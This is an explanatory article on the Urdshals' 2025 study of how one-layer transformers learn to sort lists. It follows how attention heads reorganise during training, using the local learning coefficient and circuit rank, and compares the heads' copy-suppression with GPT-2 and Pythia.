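# How Small Transformers Learn to Sort Lists: The 2025 Study by Einar and Jasmina Urdshals

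## What did the study train, and how can one layer of attention sort a list?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Large language models are transformers with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and researchers understand little about how training organises them. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), Einar Urdshals and Jasmina Urdshals studied this question on a very small scale by training single-layer transformers to sort short lists of numbers and examining the weights at many points during training. The networks learned to sort within the first hundred or so training steps but kept reorganising long afterwards. Their attention heads, the components that move information from one place in the sequence to another, came to divide the work in one of a few distinct ways. The spacing of the numbers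 in the training lists strongly influenced which division appeared.

### Watching structure form

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into parts a person can understand, and it usually starts from a trained network. Developmental interpretability follows the structure as it forms during training. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues chose the name in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023) by analogy with developmental biology, which explains an organism through the key steps in its development from an embryo. They expected much of a network's structure to appear in phase transitions, which are sudden reorganisations. Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour, describes such transitions. They also listed ways this expectation could fail, for instance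 if networks acquire most of their structure gradually.

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes the field more loosely, as a move from static analysis of trained models to the study of training itself. The sorting study is closer to this description. It uses a complexity measure from singular learning theory, the local learning coefficient, but the changes it records need not all be phase transitions.

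Sorting suited a plan by Hoogland and colleagues to begin with networks whose final structure was already known, so that they could compare it with what they saw during training. Others had already worked out the sorting network's finished circuits. The network also takes little compute to train. Einar and Jasmina Urdshals ran everything on two models of consumer graphics card and could retrain the network on more than thirty different datasets, changing the lists or the architecture. They expected the lessons to extend beyond sorting because of the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks of different sizes and designs develop similar internal patterns.

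Einar and Jasmina Urdshals first described the work in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*. Short versions followed at two workshops of the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference. Urdshals and Nasufi (2024), *Structure Development in List Sorting Transformers*, appeared at the NeurReps workshop, and a paper with the same title and abstract appeared at a workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks. Nasufi is Jasmina Urdshals, and the NeurIPS programme lists her as Urdshals. The full paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 30 January 2025.

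The full paper credits both authors equally. According to the 2024 post, Einar Urdshals ran all the experiments and made the figures for that earlier stage, Jasmina Urdshals contributed to the analysis and interpretation, and they wrote the post together. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organisation that works on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, supervised the project. He was also first author of the 2023 proposal, so the study applies tools from its supervisor's own research programme. Reviewers at the journal TMLR suggested additional experiments.

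### The network and its task

A transformer processes its input as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary in this study has 52 tokens: the whole numbers from 0 to 50 and a separator, SEP. Nothing in the input marks 17 as larger than 16, so the network has to learn the order of the numbers as well as how to sort a list.

Each training sequence consists of ten different numbers in random order, then SEP, then the same ten numbers sorted. At every position, the network produces 52 scores, called logits, one for each token that might come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss, which training is designed to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability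 of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01. The loss counts only the ten predictions that start at SEP, because the numbers before it are in random order and can't be predicted.

The authors call the following configuration their baseline and vary it one feature at a time.

| Setting | Baseline | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 1 attention layer, 2 heads | the heads work side by side |
| Residual stream | 96 | numbers that represent each position inside the network |
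| Head dimension | 48 | size of the channel through which each head reads and writes |
| Training data | 150,000 lists | numbers sampled uniformly, without repeats |
| Batch size | 512 | lists per weight update |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | the rule for updating weights, and its step size |
| Weight decay | 0.005 | a steady shrinking of the weights |
| Layer normalisation | present | rescales internal activations to a standard size |

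A network would not sort new lists well by memorising the training lists. There are about 12.8 billion ways to pick ten different numbers out of 51, and 150,000 lists cover roughly one in 85,000 of them. The authors tested the network on lists from the same distribution, checked that none of them had occurred in training, and saw no difference between training and validation loss.

### Two tables for each head

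The study mainly examines the QK and OV circuits, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector of 96 numbers. This vector is the residual stream at that position, and each head reads from the stream and adds its result back. At the end, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into 52 logits. Ordinary transformers also contain MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues found much harder to interpret. The sorting network is called "attention-only" because it has no MLP layers.

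A head does two separable things, each with two learned matrices. It selects which tokens to read from, and it writes something based on what it read. For selection, the query matrix $W_Q$ acts on the current token, and the key matrix $W_K$ acts on each token the head can read, meaning those at the current and earlier positions. The match between the two gives an attention score, and softmax converts the scores into shares that sum to one. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what each token contributes if the head attends to it.

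Elhage and colleagues multiplied these matrices together with the embedding and unembedding, so that both ends of the calculation are tokens and a person can read the result directly. In the convention of the sorting study, and with each head using its own four matrices,

$$\text{QK circuit} = W_E\, W_Q\, W_K^T\, W_E^T, \qquad \text{OV circuit} = W_E\, W_V\, W_O\, W_U .$$

(The superscript $T$ means that rows and columns change places. Elhage and colleagues use the opposite matrix convention, so their formulas look different and mean the same.)

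The QK product multiplies matrices of sizes 52 × 96, 96 × 48, 48 × 96 and 96 × 52, in that order, which gives a 52 × 52 table. The entry in row 3, column 5 is the score with which a current token 3 attends to a 5. The OV product is also a 52 × 52 table, but its row 5 lists how much attention to a 5 raises or lowers the logit of each possible output. Two heads give four tables, small enough to print as heat maps and inspect by eye. In a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries.

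The tables leave out layer normalisation and a token's position in the sequence. They also leave out the direct path from embedding to unembedding, which bypasses the attention heads. That path depends only on the current token, so it can favour 6 over 40 as the successor of 3, but it carries no information about which numbers are in the list.

### Sorting one number at a time

The study illustrates the task with a list of three numbers: [8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8]. The network has to produce 3 at SEP, 5 at the sorted 3, and 8 at the sorted 5.

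At SEP, the head attends most to the smallest number in the list, which is 3. The OV circuit copies the number attended to, so attention to 3 raises the logit for 3 above the others. So the first output is 3.

Now 3 is the current token, so row 3 of the QK table applies. Its scores are low for 3 and anything smaller, highest for numbers just above 3, and gradually lower for larger numbers. The list contains two numbers larger than 3, which are 5 and 8. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 scores 6, 8 scores 2, and everything else scores far lower. Softmax then gives 5 about 98% of the attention and 8 about 2%. The head adds OV rows to the logits in the same proportions, 98% of row 5 and 2% of row 8. Since each row peaks at its own number, 5 gets the highest logit.

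When the current token is 5, only 8 is larger, so attention goes to 8 and the network outputs 8. Attention can still read the numbers already sorted, but they don't interfere because none is larger than the current one. After the final 8, there are no numbers left to output, and the loss excludes that position.

In this procedure, the next number is the smallest one in the list that is larger than the last number in the sorted part. A single lookup can find it, so one layer is enough, and the model doesn't need a counter or a record of how much of the list remains. On a heat map, the algorithm appears as a bright band just above the diagonal of the QK table and a bright diagonal in the OV table.

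Choosing the smallest number larger than the current one works because no number repeats. Benjamin Qi and Ziqian Zhong, who reverse-engineered their own one-head sorters in January 2023, pointed out that with duplicates the correct next token may equal the current one, in which case this rule gives the wrong answer. Their network for distinct numbers used the rule and sorted every possible case. A comparable network trained on lists with repeats reached 98.6% accuracy on random lists, and they believed it used a mixture of two methods.

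### What was already known about the finished sorter

Sorting fixed-length lists was the first beginner exercise in *Interpreting Algorithmic Problems*, part of a collection of open problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Mateusz Bagiński and Gabin Kolly worked on this exercise at a hackathon, in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (2023). Their one-layer network searched the unsorted list for tokens greater than the current one and gave more weight to the nearer ones. This pattern was clearest with a single head, and extra heads led to more complicated algorithms. The Urdshals' 2024 post confirmed that one head is enough. Their one-head model reached 100% accuracy at about step 100, roughly a third of one pass through the training data at 512 lists per step.

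The baseline has two heads, although one can sort a list. This makes it interesting to follow, because the task does not dictate how the heads should share the work.

Callum McDougall introduced the two-head version as a puzzle in *Mech Interp Challenge* (October 2023). He published a trained sorter and invited readers to reverse-engineer it completely and to find inputs that would fool it. His November 2023 instalment of the series gave the solution. The model mainly used the algorithm above, but its weights were messier than the ideal in two ways.

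The two attention heads had split the numbers between them. The less important head handled values from roughly 28 to 37, and the other handled most of the rest.

The other concerns numbers that are close together. When a list contains $x < y < z$ in a tight cluster, the current token $x$ often attends more to $z$ than to $y$, which ought to produce a mistake. The OV circuit corrects for this. Attention to a number raises that number's logit a lot, raises those of slightly smaller numbers a little, and lowers those of slightly larger ones. In another invented example, $y$ gets 45% of the attention and $z$ gets 55%, and full attention to a number would add 10 to its own logit, add 4 to that of the neighbour below and subtract 2 from that of the neighbour above. Then $y$ gets 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 4 = 6.7 and $z$ gets 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 2 = 4.6, so the network still outputs $y$. The description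 of QK as finding the answer and OV as copying it is therefore a simplification, since both circuits do some of the sorting when numbers are close together. McDougall also found that lists with large jumps between neighbours could cause the network to make mistakes, because such jumps are rare in randomly drawn training lists.

These accounts mostly describe networks at the end of training, although Qi and Zhong did plot how one QK table changed during training. Urdshals and Urdshals retrained McDougall's puzzle network and tracked its circuits throughout, along with the loss and two measures of complexity. They found that the network develops McDougall's split between the heads, which they call vocabulary-splitting, only after it can already sort. They also found a different end state, copy-suppression, in which one head copies every number and the other lowers the copied numbers' scores.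 They then varied the number of heads, the regularisation and above all the training lists to find out what leads a network to one arrangement or the other.

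## How does the study measure complexity while the network is still learning?

The loss falls steeply while the network learns to sort and changes much less afterwards, so it reveals little about how the heads then reorganise. Networks can also reach the same loss in different ways, such as memorising their training data or using a general rule. Urdshals and Urdshals therefore tracked two measures of complexity alongside the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies to any neural network, while circuit rank applies only to attention heads.

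### Shrinking the allowed loss

A network's weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. For the baseline, the embedding, unembedding and head matrices alone give about 47,000 dimensions. Each point has a loss, and training moves towards points where the loss is lower. Suppose that training has reached a minimum, $w^*$, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Many points near $w^*$ are almost as good. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the nearby region in which the loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\epsilon$. The LLC, written $\lambda$, is the rate at which this volume shrinks as $\epsilon$ approaches zero:

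$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln \epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant, and $m$ is a whole number called the local multiplicity. The factor containing $m$ is a slowly changing correction that disappears when $m = 1$, as in the one-weight examples below.

If a network has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the loss stays below $\epsilon$ as long as $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The "volume" is the length of that interval, $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. With an allowed loss of 0.01, the weight can move by 0.1 in either direction in the first case and by about 0.32 in the second.

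Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define the LLC by halving the allowed loss:

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

Halving $\epsilon$ leaves $2^{-1/2}$, or about 71%, of the volume when the loss is $w^2$, and $2^{-1/4}$, or about 84%, when it is $w^4$. If the weight has no effect on the loss, all of the volume remains and the LLC is zero.

This form also explains why the flatter case counts as simpler. Each halving of the allowed loss requires a more precise description of the weight, which takes an extra half a bit for $w^2$ and a quarter of a bit for $w^4$. Ten halvings add 5 bits for $w^2$ and 2.5 for $w^4$. A solution with a low LLC still works when its weights are specified only roughly, so it has a shorter description.

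If each weight has its own term in the loss, the weights' contributions to the LLC add up. The loss $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, whereas three squared terms would give 3/2. The LLC therefore resembles a count of the weights in use, with each ordinary weight adding 1/2. Weights in a neural network also multiply each other, which gives them more freedom to vary. The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ has an LLC of only 1/4, because when either weight is zero, the other can take any value without changing the loss. Similarly, if an attention head's output matrix is zero, its value matrix can change without affecting the network's output.

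Urdshals and Urdshals describe the LLC as an estimate of how broad the valley around a solution is. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) advise against this picture because the LLC doesn't depend on how steeply a quadratic valley curves. For example, the valley of $100w^2$ is ten times narrower than that of $w^2$ at every allowed loss. But halving the allowed loss shrinks each valley to 71% of its previous width, so both have an LLC of 1/2.

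### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Measuring a volume directly in 47,000 dimensions is impractical. The study uses an estimator that Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell_n(w) - \ell_n(w^*)\,\big].$$

In this formula, $w^*$ stands for the weights at the point in training under study, and $\ell_n(w^*)$ is their average loss on a batch of $n$ lists. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over other weight settings $w$ near $w^*$, drawn with a probability density proportional to

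$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The first term favours weights with low loss, and the second favours weights close to $w^*$, to a degree set by the localisation strength $\gamma$. The inverse temperature $\beta = 1/\ln n$ sets how much the loss counts in the sampling. For batches of 512 lists, $n\beta = 512/\ln 512 \approx 82$.

The one-weight examples show why this works. Without the localisation term, sampling from the loss $w^2$ gives a bell curve with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. The average loss equals this variance, so multiplying it by $n\beta$ gives an estimate of 1/2. For $w^4$, the average loss is $1/(4n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/4. In general, if most nearby weights are almost as good as $w^*$, the average loss rises only a little and the estimate is low.

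In the original method, $n$ is the number of training examples, so $n\beta$ would be about 12,600 for 150,000 lists. Hoogland and colleagues found such a large value impractical because it forces the sampler to take tiny steps and requires larger batches and longer runs. They replaced $n$ with the batch size in the formula, and the sorting study's value of 82 follows the same rule.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. The sampler starts at $w^*$ and repeatedly changes the weights by

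$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\big[\,n\beta\,\nabla \ell_n(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\,\big] + \text{random noise of variance } \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla \ell_n(w)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves slightly downhill, slightly back towards $w^*$, and slightly at random. The noise stops the sampler from settling at one point, so over many steps it visits the surrounding region roughly according to the density above. For each LLC value of the baseline, Urdshals and Urdshals ran four such chains. They discarded the first 30,000 steps of each chain, so that it could move away from its starting point, and used the next 30,000.

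If $\gamma$ is too small, a chain can escape to a better solution nearby, and the estimate can even become negative. If it is too large, the chain stays so close to $w^*$ that it misses much of the valley. Urdshals and Urdshals concede that choosing the settings "is not an exact science". They tried many and looked for a range in which small changes left the LLC unchanged.

### Circuit rank

Circuit rank is the sum of the matrix ranks of the QK and OV circuits, and it can be calculated without sampling. These circuits are token-by-token tables of where each head attends and what it writes. The rank of a table is the smallest number of patterns, each a single column multiplied by a single row, that add up to it. Every head works through a channel of 48 numbers, so none of its tables can have a rank above 48. In an untrained network, all four tables reach this limit, which gives a circuit rank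 of 192. If circuit rank falls during training, the tables have become combinations of fewer patterns.

Calculating circuit rank requires knowing that the network consists of attention heads and which matrices to multiply, whereas the LLC can be calculated from only the weights and the loss. Circuit rank also doesn't measure whether the tables do anything useful. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained the two-head network without layer normalisation, its circuit rank dropped sharply within the first 350 steps because weight decay pushed the tables into a very regular pattern. At that point, the network was only 20% accurate. Its LLC began to fall much later, when the heads began handling separate ranges of numbers.

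Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that a falling LLC, unlike a falling circuit rank, indicates a solution that is both simpler and good at the task. The definition of the LLC doesn't fully support this, because the LLC depends on how the loss changes around a solution, not on how low the loss is. The LLC is also low at the very start of training, when the network can't sort. A fall in the LLC indicates a better solution only if the loss has stayed the same or fallen.

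### Trading loss against simplicity

Singular learning theory combines loss and complexity in Watanabe's free energy formula. The formula concerns Bayesian inference, which doesn't pick a single setting of the weights but spreads probability over all of them and updates it as data arrive. For a region around a solution $w^*$, after $n$ examples, the free energy is approximately

$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\,\ln n .$$

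Regions with lower free energy receive more probability. The first term of the free energy penalises loss and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly.

In an invented example, a simple solution has a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 20, and a complex one has a loss of 0.04 and an LLC of 60. After 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 188 and 454, so the simple solution is strongly favoured. After 100,000 examples, they are about 5,230 and 4,691, so the complex solution is favoured. The switch comes at roughly 43,000 examples, when the complex solution's lower loss begins to outweigh its higher LLC.

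When two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one, with the lower LLC, is favoured by a factor of about $n$ raised to the difference between their LLCs. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution. If this reasoning carried over to ordinary training, it would explain why a network that already sorts well might move to a simpler solution.

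It is uncertain whether this carries over to gradient training, which follows one setting of the weights step by step and doesn't compare the volumes of whole regions. Wang and Murfet, who use the LLC to steer which solution a network learns, cite some theoretical and empirical support for the link but state that it "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". In addition, the theory's standard examples involve the loss falling while the LLC rises. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a fall in the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but they consider a full theoretical explanation of such falls an open problem.

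### Finding stages in the LLC curve

Einar and Jasmina Urdshals modelled their use of the LLC on the work of Hoogland and colleagues, who first released their paper in 2024 and published it in the journal TMLR in 2025. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers. One was a language model with two layers and about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression. Each of its inputs contained example pairs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next value.

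Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, which gave five stages per model. They then looked for changes in structure or behaviour within each stage.

| Model | Training steps | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | +26.4 | predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | learns common short sequences and uses token positions |
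| Language | 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | heads that attend to the previous token begin to form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | heads that continue repeated sequences form |
| Language | 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | no significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | +21.4 | learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | +149 | learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | gets worse on unusually large inputs; many final normalisation weights go to zero |
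| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | both trends continue, and the loss of weights spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | +3.56 | no significant change found |

Retraining from other random starting points produced similar stages. For the regression model, curvature-based measures revealed only one of the four boundaries, so the LLC detected changes that simpler measures of flatness missed.

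The two large falls in the regression model are the most relevant to the sorting study, because the model became simpler while its loss kept improving slightly. Hoogland and colleagues could only partly explain them. As normalisation weights went to zero, the output stopped depending on many other weights, and they conjectured that this accounts for part of the falls. They could not explain the small fall in the language model, but suggested that it might involve interactions between heads.

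Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. After training has ended, researchers find a transition in the curve and match it to a known event. Nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition in advance. This is a fair description of the work on the language model, where Hoogland and colleagues were looking for heads that earlier work had already described. Some matches could also be coincidental, because the curve has several bends and the network has many changing parts.

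The sorting study is retrospective too, but its explanations are easier to find because a researcher can print the four tables from before and after a fall in the LLC and see which numbers each head handles. This makes the sorting network useful for studying what a simplification looks like inside a transformer.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network in training hasn't reached one. The sampler could therefore drift towards nearby points with lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues were surprised that the estimator works at all far from a minimum. They got stable estimates throughout training with strong enough localisation, but had no theoretical explanation for this. Urdshals and Urdshals, citing Lau and colleagues, trust the order of the LLC values from different stages of training, but not the values themselves.

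That is a reasonable basis for following one network over time when the sampler settings are fixed. Comparing different networks is harder because the settings changed from run to run. In the small-gap run below, neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists are about 2.2 apart on average, compared with 4.7 in the baseline.

| Run | $\gamma$ | Step size | Recorded steps per chain | $n\beta$ |
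|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56 | 0.00003 | 30,000 | 82 |
| Small-gap lists | 32 | 0.00005 | 5,000 | 82 |
| One head | 32 | 0.0001 | 2,000 | 82 |
| No weight decay | 56 | 0.000003 | 65,000 | 82 |
| No layer normalisation | 32 | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 26 |

These choices affect the estimate even in the simplest example, the loss $w^2$. With the localisation term included, the estimate is $n\beta/(2n\beta + \gamma)$ instead of exactly 1/2. The baseline settings give 0.37 and the small-gap settings give 0.42 for the same solution. For the steeper loss $100w^2$, both settings give almost exactly 0.50, so the size of the error depends on how steeply the loss rises around the solution.

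This matters because Urdshals and Urdshals compare the two runs directly. They report a considerably lower LLC at the end of the small-gap run and use it to help explain why that network resists further change. In the $w^2$ example, the small-gap run's weaker localisation raises the estimate, so it would not produce this lower value. In a real network, however, weaker localisation could also lower the estimate by letting the sampler drift to weights with lower loss. The two estimates also use different training lists and therefore different loss functions. The reported difference may well be real, but its size means little without a rerun under matched settings.

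Later work gives more support to comparisons within a single run. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with a higher LLC are harder to compress, as the argument about description length implies. They used saved copies from many points in the training of the Pythia language models, which ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found how few values they could use before the loss rose by 0.5. Within each model, this minimum rose almost linearly with the LLC estimate over a wide range of training. The fits, which left out some of the saved copies, had an $R^2$ of at least 0.98.

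The result is weaker than that figure suggests, because the LLC and the number of values required both tend to rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues got similar curves when they plotted the number of values against training time. They also list their LLC estimates as unrealistic, since these were only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights. They don't fully understand why the estimates change with the inverse temperature, whose effect should cancel out in theory. They therefore compare LLC values only within one model, under the same settings throughout training. The sorting study's comparison between its baseline and small-gap runs does not meet that condition.

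## What stages does the sorting network pass through?

Urdshals and Urdshals divide the baseline run into three stages: initial learning, head-overlapping and vocabulary-splitting. A network that trains on lists with smaller gaps passes through the same three and then enters a fourth, copy-suppression. The stages are easiest to see on the diagonals of the two OV tables. When a head attends to a number, it copies the number if its diagonal entry is positive and lowers the number's score if the entry is negative.

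### The baseline run

Initial learning takes about a hundred steps. The loss falls steeply and the LLC climbs, while circuit rank stays at its starting value. Both OV tables begin to show a positive diagonal.

The loss and the LLC then flatten, and the head-overlapping stage begins. The network can already sort by this point. Each head now has a clear diagonal, but the two diagonals cover many of the same numbers, so both heads do some of the same copying.

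Vocabulary-splitting begins around step 1,000, when circuit rank starts to drop. The LLC falls moderately and then levels off. Loss falls further on baseline lists but not on small-gap lists. The overlap between the diagonals disappears, and each head ends up copying its own unbroken ranges of numbers. The baseline network keeps this arrangement until training ends.

In *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, the authors put a number on the overlap. For two tables $A$ and $B$, it is

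$$O = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} |A_{ij} - B_{ij}|}{\sum_{ij} \left(|A_{ij}| + |B_{ij}|\right)}.$$

Two tables have an overlap of 1 if they are identical and 0 if no cell has the same sign in both. The average overlap of the heads' QK and OV tables peaked when the LLC did and fell with it.

The QK tables changed later than the OV tables. They changed only slightly while the LLC was falling, and settled into triangular blocks long after it had levelled off. The LLC curve does not show this last reorganisation.

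### From splitting to suppression

The small-gap network, trained on lists whose sorted neighbours are 2.2 apart on average, begins the same way, but its heads split the numbers into more ranges than the baseline's heads do. Head 1's ranges then keep shrinking, while head 2 takes over the numbers that head 1 no longer copies. The LLC continues to fall, and the network gets worse at sorting baseline lists.

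The LLC reaches its minimum when head 1's ranges cannot shrink any further. Head 1 then develops a negative diagonal across all the numbers, and head 2 copies all of them. Their QK tables are similar by this point, so the two heads attend to mostly the same tokens but produce opposite outputs for them.

Urdshals and Urdshals tested both networks on baseline lists and small-gap lists throughout training. The copy-suppressing network ends with a considerably larger loss on baseline lists than the baseline network has on small-gap lists. They take this and the larger fall in the LLC as a sign that the copy-suppressing network has found a simpler solution specialised to small gaps.

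The comparison is uneven because about 36% of neighbouring numbers in the random baseline lists are only 1 or 2 apart. The baseline network therefore trained on many small gaps, while the other network trained on few large ones.

### Where one stage ends and the next begins

Urdshals and Urdshals drew the boundaries between stages partly by eye, looking for changes in the slope of a curve, peaks and troughs, and visible changes in the tables. They required some combination of these signs but no fixed set, so another researcher could place a boundary at a different step.

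Hoogland and colleagues instead placed their stage boundaries at turning points of the LLC curve. Urdshals and Urdshals acknowledge that they would not have found a head-overlapping stage if they had used turning points without consulting the tables. They would still have found the later stages. The tables do show the overlap, so the only doubt is whether it should count as a separate stage or as the end of initial learning.

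Someone relying on the curves alone would also miss some changes. In a network with three heads, one head switched from copying to suppressing at around step 5,859. The switch showed up only as a fall in the loss on small-gap lists, not in the LLC, circuit rank or training-distribution loss.

### What the suppressing head does

Copy-suppression is named after a mechanism in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one attention head in the eleventh of the model's twelve layers. Callum McDougall, who set the sorting puzzle, was a lead author.

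Their opening example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, because the word is already in the text. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study of heads that promote factual answers over false statements in the prompt, also attributes the effect of those heads to general copy suppression.

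The GPT-2 head spreads the model's probability over more tokens and reduces overconfidence, whereas most other heads do the opposite. McDougall and colleagues caution that this may be a side effect of suppressing naive copying, and they do not know why such heads form.

Urdshals and Urdshals found the reverse in the small-gap network. They replaced each head's output in turn with its average over the dataset. Doing this to the suppressing head left the accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly. It also raised the Shannon entropy of the predictions, $-\sum p \ln p$, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. They concluded that the suppressing head makes the network's predictions more confident.

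As an invented example, suppose the probability of the correct number drops from 0.99 to 0.97 and a single wrong number gets the rest. The network still outputs the correct number, but its loss rises from 0.010 to 0.030 and its entropy from 0.056 to 0.135.

The contrast with GPT-2 is weaker than it looks. A network that already sorts every list correctly can reduce its loss only by giving the correct tokens more probability, so almost any head that helps it will appear to add confidence. Replacing the copying head's output, for example, also raised the entropy. Urdshals and Urdshals similarly suggest that suppression adjusts confidence in whichever direction reduces the loss, lowering confidence in GPT-2, which is often wrong, and raising it in a sorter that is always right. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two very different models.

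It is also unclear how a head with a negative diagonal adds confidence, since attending to the correct number lowers that number's score. The head may attend less sharply than the copying head. Suppose the correct number is 5 and its main competitor is 8. The copying head gives them 90% and 10% of its attention and adds 10 times each share to their logits, which gives 5 a lead of 8.0. The suppressing head subtracts 2 times its own shares. If those are 40% and 60%, it subtracts 0.8 from the logit for 5 and 1.2 from the logit for 8, and the lead grows to 8.4. If they are 90% and 10%, the lead shrinks to 6.4. Entries off the diagonal of the OV table could also explain the added confidence. The tests do not distinguish between these explanations.

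The two models also differ in architecture. In GPT-2, the suppressing head comes after the copying heads, so it receives their prediction as input, and its circuit includes an MLP layer. The sorting network has no MLP layers, and its two heads run in parallel, so the suppressing head can't use the other head's prediction as input.

When a copying head in GPT-2 fails, the suppressing head has less to suppress, which partly makes up for the damage. McDougall and colleagues found that this effect accounted for 39% of the model's self-repair on a task of completing sentences with the right name. The sorting network's suppressing head can't adjust in response to such a failure. Its OV table resembles the one in GPT-2, but the head lacks the detection step in McDougall and colleagues' definition of copy-suppression. The 2024 post more cautiously called this kind of head an "anti-state".

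Suppression also follows copying in the training of some language models. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia models unfinished sentences, such as one where Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The correct next word is Mary, the name that appears only once. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million weights favoured the once-mentioned name over the repeated name in only 32% of cases. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention. By step 3,000, it gave 85%. When they put the fully trained head's weights into the step-2,000 model, the model's preference for the correct name moved 35% of the way to its final value.

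Suppression helps to correct wrong answers in Pythia but does not affect accuracy in the sorting network. The sorting network's suppressing head also starts as a copying head. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops first, and their results do not show whether suppression forms because there is copying to correct.

### One, three and four heads

A model with one head cannot divide the sorting between heads, but its LLC still fell slightly at around step 1,000, when accuracy was already 100%. Circuit rank also fell, and regular stripes appeared alongside the diagonal of the OV table.

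In the three-head model, the loss fell rapidly until step 133, when all the heads copied overlapping ranges. They had begun to split the numbers three ways by the time the LLC peaked. As the LLC fell, the third head kept only a small range, and it later became the suppressing head described above. The other two divided the numbers much as the baseline's heads do.

The four-head network took much longer to settle. As its LLC fell, three heads split the numbers among themselves and the fourth began suppressing. After about 87,000 steps, two of the copying heads were handling similar ranges. By step 150,000, one of them copied every number and did most of the sorting, while the other copying heads made small adjustments. The LLC dropped slightly during this change. At 512 lists per step, 150,000 steps is 512 passes through the training data, so an arrangement that looks final can still change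 very late.

### Removing weight decay and layer normalisation

Urdshals and Urdshals also trained the two-head network without weight decay, without layer normalisation, and with neither. The 2024 post measured how regular the tables were with a translational symmetry score. Moving from 3 to 5 is the same sorting problem as moving from 23 to 25, so the entries in an ideal table should depend only on the difference between the two numbers. The score is higher when entries vary little along lines parallel to the diagonal and a lot across them.

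| Network | Learns to sort | Fall in LLC | Circuit rank | Highest symmetry score | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | about step 100 | from about step 1,000 | falls | 1.75 | clear |
| No weight decay | step 133 | steps 1,985–10,066 | constant | 0.8 | clear only below about 20 |
| No layer normalisation | about 90% accuracy after 60,000 steps | from about step 27,000 to step 60,000 | collapses at steps 71–348 | 1.25 | present, but one head handles most numbers |
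| Neither | by about step 391 | from about step 400 to step 10,000 | roughly constant | 0.35 | partial, below about 20 |

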